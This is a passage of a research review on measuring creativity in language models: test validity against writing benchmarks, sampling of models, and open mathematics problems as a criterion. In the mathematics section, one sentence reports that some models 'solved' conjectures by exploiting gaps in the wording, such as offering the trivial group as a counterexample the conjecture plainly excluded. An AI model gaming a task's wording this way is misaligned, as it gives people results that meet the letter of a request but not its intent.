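Researchers can try to make a model's answers more varied by changing its instructions. Wenger and Kenett told models that they were creative assistants about to take a creativity assessment, and promised $200 for the highest score. The average distance between the models' AUT lists rose from .459 to .576, which closed about two-fifths of the gap with people. Telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also raised it, to .492, so part of the gain may come simply from changing the standard instructions.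 *IDEAFix* (2026) tested prompts meant to stop models from settling on obvious ideas. Some made individual ideas more novel, but the models' ideas as a whole stayed close together.

Changing the wording of a prompt can shift a model's average score by more than its standard error. In Haase and colleagues' study, Claude 3.5 averaged the 49th percentile of human DAT scores when the prompt gave only the rules, and the 78th when it also named the test. The standard error over 100 runs was under two percentile points for each prompt. It measured only the random variation between runs of the same prompt, so a researcher who used one prompt would not have known that different wording could move the result by 29 points.

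When Schapiro and colleagues raised the temperature from 1.0 to 2.0, which would be expected to increase variety, GPT-5.4 used "quasar" in all 40 lists, and the number of different words hardly changed. The setting may not have taken effect, since Moon and colleagues note that newer models often don't let users adjust it. Command R+ also changed little, but its answers were already varied.

Nath, Dayan and Stevenson (2024), in *Characterising the Creative Process in Humans and Large Language Models*, studied whether temperature affects how a model moves from one idea to the next. They counted how often students and eight models jumped to a new category of use for a brick or a paperclip. Temperatures between 0 and 1 did not change the number of jumps. Some models kept to a few categories for one object and jumped between many for the other. The correlation between the number of jumps for the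 two objects was lower in models (.22) than in students (.42).

As a group, the eight models jumped between categories about as often as the students, so Nath and colleagues advise researchers to use many models to approximate the human range. This is compatible with Wenger and Kenett's result, because two test-takers can change category equally often while one gives common ideas and the other gives rare ones. A mixed group of models may therefore search as people do but still produce a narrower set of ideas.

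Assigning personas is another way to make one model stand in for many people. According to Domanti and colleagues, researchers in the earlier study that found rigid word networks in several models told the models to play people in 30 common occupations, such as chef. Each persona is a different prompt to the same model, so differences between personas show how the model portrays each occupation, and its answers are still not independent.

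### Models as a population

Treating each model as one test-taker solves the problem of repeated runs, but researchers must still choose which models to sample. Wenger and Kenett chose one from each developer so that closely related versions wouldn't dominate. Patel and colleagues randomly drew one model per developer for each period, 1,000 times over. Similarity rose over time in every repetition, so the trend doesn't depend on which model represents a developer.

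Models from different developers may still not be independent. Wenger and Kenett found that five versions of Meta's Llama differed from one another about as much as unrelated models did (.441 against .445). Either the Llama versions are unusually varied, or models from different companies are nearly as similar as versions of the same model. Developers train on overlapping data, and some train new models on the output of other models, which Patel and colleagues' method can't detect.

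There are also few models to sample. According to *GYROval*, standard tests on panels of 11 to 20 models give false positives 8 to 12 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5. Lin recommends treating a comparison of fewer than about five models as a description of those models, and generalising across test items instead. Generalising across items is possible with the AUT, which can use any number of objects, but not with the DAT, which has only one item.

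The right sample also depends on the population. A study of what current technology can do might weight every developer equally, while a study of the ideas people get from chatbots should weight models by how many people use them. Patel and colleagues cite a figure of more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in July 2025. For the second kind of study, many runs of ChatGPT are therefore a reasonable sample.

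### One answer at a time

Defenders of the usual comparisons can reply that each user sees only the answer they receive. A teacher who asks for an unusual use for a brick doesn't care whether a thousand other teachers got the same suggestion. If the suggestion is better than what the teacher would have thought of, the model has helped, and the average quality of single answers is the right measure of that help.

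The reply holds for users who need one good idea and won't compete with others who had the same help. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of variety in models' output, argues that the value of variety depends on the task, and that creative writing and brainstorming are among the tasks that benefit from it. A novelist who asks for twenty plots needs the plots to differ, and a company whose fifty employees consult the same chatbot needs each of them to get different ideas.

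Wenger and Kenett describe an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which readers judged stories written with GPT-4's help more creative than stories people wrote alone. But the stories written with GPT-4's help were also more similar to each other.

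## Whether test scores predict creative work

In people, scores on divergent thinking tests correlate only weakly with creative achievement, at about .2. Schapiro and colleagues carried out the first large study of this link in language models. They gave four tests to 55 models and compared the scores with the models' results on seven published benchmarks of creative work.

The tests were the Divergent Association Task (DAT), a version of the DAT with a cue word (CDAT), 30 items from the Remote Associates Test (RAT), and PACE, a word-chain test that Qiu and Hu proposed in 2025. In PACE, a program measures how far each new word in a chain lies from the earlier ones. The team scored every test except the RAT with three sets of word vectors and averaged the results.

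Three of the benchmarks concern creative writing. On Chatbot Arena, users submit their own writing requests and vote for the better of two replies. EQ-Bench has 32 prompts, and Claude Sonnet compares the models' replies. In Mazur Creative Writing, models write short stories that include required characters, objects and motives, and several LLM judges answer about 18 questions on each story.

The Hivemind benchmark and NoveltyBench measure how much a model's answers differ when it receives the same open-ended question repeatedly. Kombine tests models on blending unrelated things into new concepts. In LiveIdeaBench, a model proposes a research idea based on one scientific keyword, and LLM judges rate the idea for originality, feasibility and three other qualities.

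### Validity and specificity

Schapiro and colleagues report two figures for each pair of test and benchmark. Validity, *v*, is the correlation between models' scores on the two. Specificity, *s*, is the correlation between the test score and the part of the benchmark score that accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, doesn't predict. If *v* is high and *s* is near zero, the test predicts writing quality only because it tracks general ability.

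Correcting for general capability matters because more capable models also do better on creative benchmarks. Arena writing scores correlate at .87 with scores on MMLU-Pro, an exam that involves no creative writing. The correlation with MMLU-Pro is .77 for EQ-Bench and .47 for Mazur.

If R is the benchmark's correlation with capability and *a* is the test's, then

s = (v − aR) / √(1 − R²)

The three correlations limit one another. A test and a benchmark that both follow capability closely must also follow each other, so *a* can't take just any value once *v* and R are fixed. Formally, 1 + 2vRa − a² − v² − R² can't be negative. Schapiro and colleagues put the most extreme values of *a* that this allows into the formula and get a ceiling on specificity:

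|s| ≤ v√(1 − R²) + |R|√(1 − v²)

For the Arena benchmark, R is .87 and √(1 − R²) is about .49. A test that matched the benchmark perfectly (v = 1) could have a specificity of at most .49, since most of what it matched would be capability. The ceiling is .82 at v = .9, and at v = .49 it is about 1.0, which is no constraint. A test would reach that last ceiling by measuring only the part of writing skill that MMLU-Pro misses.

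Schapiro and colleagues infer that a benchmark closely tied to capability leaves almost no room for specificity in any test, but this holds only for tests whose validity is close to 1. Their four tests have validities between .00 and .71 on Arena. The ceiling on specificity is at least .87 over that range, so it can't explain a low specificity there. In an earlier summary for the machine-learning conference ICML, they took the distance between existing tests and the ceiling as a sign that better tests are possible. They may be, but nearly any test will fall far below a ceiling of 1.

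### What the tests predicted

Each cell below gives validity, then specificity, with statistically significant figures in bold. Specificity covers fewer models because some have no MMLU-Pro score.

| Benchmark | Models | DAT | CDAT | PACE | RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena writing | 54, 40 | **.49**, **.39** | .00, .01 | **.71**, **.41** | **.62**, .15 |
| EQ-Bench writing | 35, 26 | **.76**, **.53** | .04, .01 | **.71**, .30 | **.44**, .08 |
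| Mazur writing | 21, 17 | **.61**, **.68** | .29, .39 | **.76**, **.52** | **.51**, .28 |
| Kombine | 20, 18 | **.69**, .32 | −.06, −.26 | **.70**, .22 | **.58**, .14 |

The DAT is the only test that predicts all three writing benchmarks beyond what MMLU-Pro predicts. MMLU-Pro accounts for 76 per cent of the variation in Arena scores, and the DAT predicts about 15 per cent of the remainder, or 4 percentage points of the total. On Mazur, MMLU-Pro accounts for only 22 per cent, and the DAT predicts about 46 per cent of the remainder, or 36 points. This is a surprisingly good result for a test that a mechanical search can beat, and better than any the DAT has had in people.

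The RAT correlates with all three writing benchmarks, but none of these correlations is significant once the team controls for capability. Working backwards through the formula from the Arena figures gives correlations with MMLU-Pro of about .63 for the RAT, .58 for PACE and .34 for the DAT. These estimates are rough because the validities and specificities come from slightly different sets of models. Schapiro and colleagues conclude that the RAT is effectively a proxy for general capability.

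GPT-5 nano, a small model, solved 28 of the 30 items on the Remote Associates Test and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 26, but on EQ-Bench, Opus is one of the best writers on the list and GPT-5 nano is one of the worst. Twelve models got 28 or 29 items right, so the test barely separates the stronger models. A model that has learned many common phrases will also find more of the answers.

Nakajima and colleagues designed the CDAT to improve on the DAT, but it predicts none of the writing benchmarks. Its relevance score, however, which the final CDAT score uses only as a threshold, correlates .50 with Arena and .42 with EQ-Bench. This pattern fits the geometry of the test, which penalises staying close to the cue.

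No test predicts the diversity of a model's outputs. The Divergent Association Task (DAT) has a validity of .30 on Hivemind and .06 on NoveltyBench, and its specificity is close to zero on both. More capable models tend to give less varied answers. MMLU-Pro scores correlate at −.59 with Hivemind and −.32 with NoveltyBench. Schapiro and colleagues use the term "jagged creativity" for this split between point and distributional creativity.

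None of the tests specifically predicts scientific ideation. PACE correlates with LiveIdeaBench at .43 and .44 under two of the three sets of vectors, but its specificity is only .28, and the DAT's is .20. In an earlier version of the paper, a new test did predict scientific ideation. It asks for ten nouns that differ from one another but could each apply metaphorically to several unrelated words. The current version covers only the four existing tests.

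### How firm the results are

The earlier version also used a stricter control for capability. It removed MMLU-Pro together with each model's overall Arena ranking, which comes from votes on requests of every kind. These are the specificities on the writing benchmarks, with the current version's figure first and the earlier one second:

| Test | Arena | EQ-Bench | Mazur |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAT | .39, .05 | .53, .41 | .68, .49 |
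| PACE | .41, .11 | .30, .21 | .52, .14 |
| RAT | .15, −.02 | .08, −.04 | .28, .07 |

The earlier version concluded that PACE was mostly a proxy for capability, but in the current version PACE predicts two writing benchmarks beyond capability. Some of the difference may come from the set of models, but the change in the control for capability is the likelier cause. Overall Arena rankings correlate .98 with Arena writing scores, so controlling for them removes nearly all the variation in those scores, including differences in writing skill. Controlling for MMLU-Pro alone probably removes too little. A model that follows instructions carefully will write better stories to order and may also do better on word tests, and a multiple-choice exam measures only part of that ability. The findings that hold under both controls are the DAT's link with EQ-Bench and Mazur and the RAT's lack of specificity.

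The results also depend on the choice of word vectors. Under GloVe, which the original test used, the DAT's specificity is .29 on Arena, .31 on EQ-Bench and .55 on Mazur, and only the Mazur figure is significant. The EQ-Bench result is evidence against the idea that the DAT predicts good writing only because some models use more rare words. Rare words raise scores most under GloVe, so GloVe would then show the strongest link, but on EQ-Bench it shows the weakest.

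Many of the cells contain few models. With 17 models and a specificity of .68, the true value could be anywhere from about .3 to .9. The null results are even weaker evidence. If a test's true correlation with output diversity were .3, a study of 25 models would find it significant only about three times in ten. The Hivemind scores are also approximate. The benchmark's paper published only the share of answer pairs in each of ten similarity bands, so Schapiro and colleagues estimated each average from the midpoints of the bands. The estimates could be off by as much as .05, while the scores range only from .11 to .23. Nobody has yet found a test that predicts output diversity, but these results don't rule one out.

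Chance is less likely to explain the writing results. The paper's main table has 42 specificity figures, counting two sub-scores of the CDAT. About two of them should reach significance by chance, but six do, all for writing.

The writing benchmarks also have problems, because LLM judges score two of the three. EQ-Bench uses Claude Sonnet as its judge, and seven of the 35 models it judged in this comparison are also versions of Claude, most of which score high on the DAT. Calculated from the scores that Schapiro and colleagues list, the correlation between the DAT under GloVe and EQ-Bench is .59 across all 35 models and .42 across the 28 that aren't Claude. One developer's models therefore account for a good part of the correlation. This doesn't show that Claude overrates other Claude models, since the recent ones may simply write well, and EQ-Bench takes steps against known biases of LLM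 judges. The Mazur benchmark has changed its judges and its whole scoring method since the scores used here were recorded, but the newer results cover too few of the 55 models to be useful.

Only the Arena scores come from human readers, and the DAT's specificity is smallest for those scores and depends most on which control is used. In a convincing test of the DAT, people would read the stories without knowing which model wrote them. No one has done this for a large set of models that were also given the DAT.

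### Training a model on word associations

Correlations across models can't show whether remote association makes a model write well. A more direct check is to train a model on remote association and see whether its writing also improves. This follows Gulliksen's distinction between coaching that improves only the test score and coaching that improves other work too.

In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3 on a simplified version of the word game Codenames. The model sees a set of target words and a set of words to avoid, and gives a one-word clue that should point only to the targets. For example, "platform" could link chair, altar and stage. A second model guesses from the clue. The first gains reward for every target the second finds and loses reward for wrong guesses. The training also covered guessing.

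The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, then improved modestly on 8 of 10 creativity benchmarks and got slightly worse at reasoning. The two smaller models got substantially better at reasoning and worse on creativity. The largest model's result suggests that practice at association can transfer to other creative tasks. The smaller models' results fit better with the RAT findings, since finding one word that links several others seems to draw on general reasoning. With three models from one family, size is only one possible reason for the difference. Deshpande and colleagues also mention that an earlier attempt to train models on the DAT itself produced gains only under specific conditions.

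### One factor or several

Schapiro and colleagues found that no single test predicts every kind of creative work, but in AGC-Bench, by Beaty and colleagues, one factor accounted for 81.5 per cent of the variance across six domains. The two studies mostly measured different things, which may explain why their results appear to conflict. Schapiro and colleagues correlated short tests with single benchmarks, while Beaty and colleagues correlated averages of many creative tasks with one another.

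A test may predict a benchmark only weakly even if both measure the same general factor. If a short test correlates .5 with the factor, a benchmark correlates .9 with it, and the two share nothing else, they will correlate at .45. A study of 22 models would find that correlation statistically significant only a little more than half the time. If the benchmark also correlates only .5 with the factor, the expected correlation is .25, which a study of that size would usually fail to detect.

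AGC-Bench has no separate domain for output diversity, so a model that gave the same brilliant answer every time could come first on most of its tasks. Adding such a domain might not make the single factor look much weaker. Even if a seventh domain had no relation to the other six, the strongest factor's share would fall only from 81.5 to about 70 per cent (4.89 units out of 7). Both findings could therefore be right. The quality of single answers could depend on one broad ability, while variety across answers could be separate from it and tend to decline as models become more capable.

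The studies come closest to conflicting on scientific ideas. AGC-Bench's science and technology domain correlates at least .87 with the common factor, yet none of the tests in Schapiro and colleagues' study specifically predicts LiveIdeaBench. The simplest explanation is that a single benchmark like LiveIdeaBench is a much noisier measure than an average of several. LiveIdeaBench may also measure something unusual, since its scores hardly follow general capability. Running the DAT, AGC-Bench and a measure of diversity on the same 83 models would show which explanation is right.

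### Open mathematics problems as a criterion

All seven benchmarks are themselves tests, with purpose-made prompts or scoring rules. Psychologists who validate a test on people look for achievements outside testing, such as a published novel or a patent. Language models now have such achievements in mathematics.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published results from an unreleased model. The model attempted roughly 4,000 problems and produced 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The results solve open problems or make substantial progress on them, and a single AI agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The average result took the equivalent of about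 three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI also published many of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

A solution to an open problem has clear advantages over a test answer, such as a use for a brick, as evidence of creativity. Nobody had solved the problem before, so the solution can't have been in the training data, although the ideas behind it may have been. A checked proof is also correct whatever a judge thinks of its style, so it shows effectiveness better than any rating can.

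Originality is harder to judge, because a new result can come from a routine argument. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) collected conjectures from mathematics papers that had appeared since February 2026 and gave a random sample of 200 to OpenAI's GPT models. The models produced candidate solutions for roughly 60 per cent of them, with counterexamples about 1.3 times as common as proofs. Some solutions exploited a gap in the wording, for example by offering the trivial group (a group with only one element) as a counterexample when the conjecture plainly wasn't meant to include it. Some proofs followed closely from existing results and others were at least moderately novel, but a count of solved problems would credit all these solutions equally.

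Creative mathematicians do more than solve problems that others pose. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that they arrive at new axioms, concepts and conjectures in several different ways, so any claim about what AI can or can't do in mathematics should specify which of these ways it concerns.

Researchers can also generate new problems to use as the criterion. *ALPS* (Xie, Ye and Zhang, 2026) generates algebraic laws for which a solver must either construct an infinite structure that obeys the law or prove that none exists. A computer checks every answer, and the generator can always make new laws, so models can be tested on laws they have not seen. Eight configurations of existing automated provers together solved 2.2 per cent of 4,141 laws, and giving them twenty times the computing resources added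 only 0.6 percentage points. Success on ALPS therefore takes more than a long search, which makes it a promising criterion for a creativity test.

No published study appears to have checked the DAT, the Alternative Uses Test or any other creativity test against mathematical work of this kind. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (April 2026) describes research on models' mathematical creativity as lacking systematic standards of evaluation. The nearest evidence is from AGC-Bench, whose overall score, across 53 models, has a rank correlation of .53 with an index of mathematics benchmarks and .78 with an index of coding benchmarks. However, the problems in those mathematics benchmarks have known answers, and Beaty and colleagues did not control for general capability.

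OpenAI's release can't show whether test scores predict creative work, because it covers one model and a correlation needs many. Researchers outside the company also can't give that model the Divergent Association Task (DAT) until OpenAI releases it. A useful study would give a few dozen models the same random sample of open conjectures, have mathematicians judge how novel the correct solutions are, and compare the results with the models' test scores. Many weaker models would probably solve none of the conjectures, leaving few models to compare.

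Such a study would also have to control for general capability, since the models that solve open problems are likely to be the strongest overall. The DAT correlates about .34 with capability. If success on the conjectures correlated .9 with capability, the DAT would correlate about .31 with success through capability alone.
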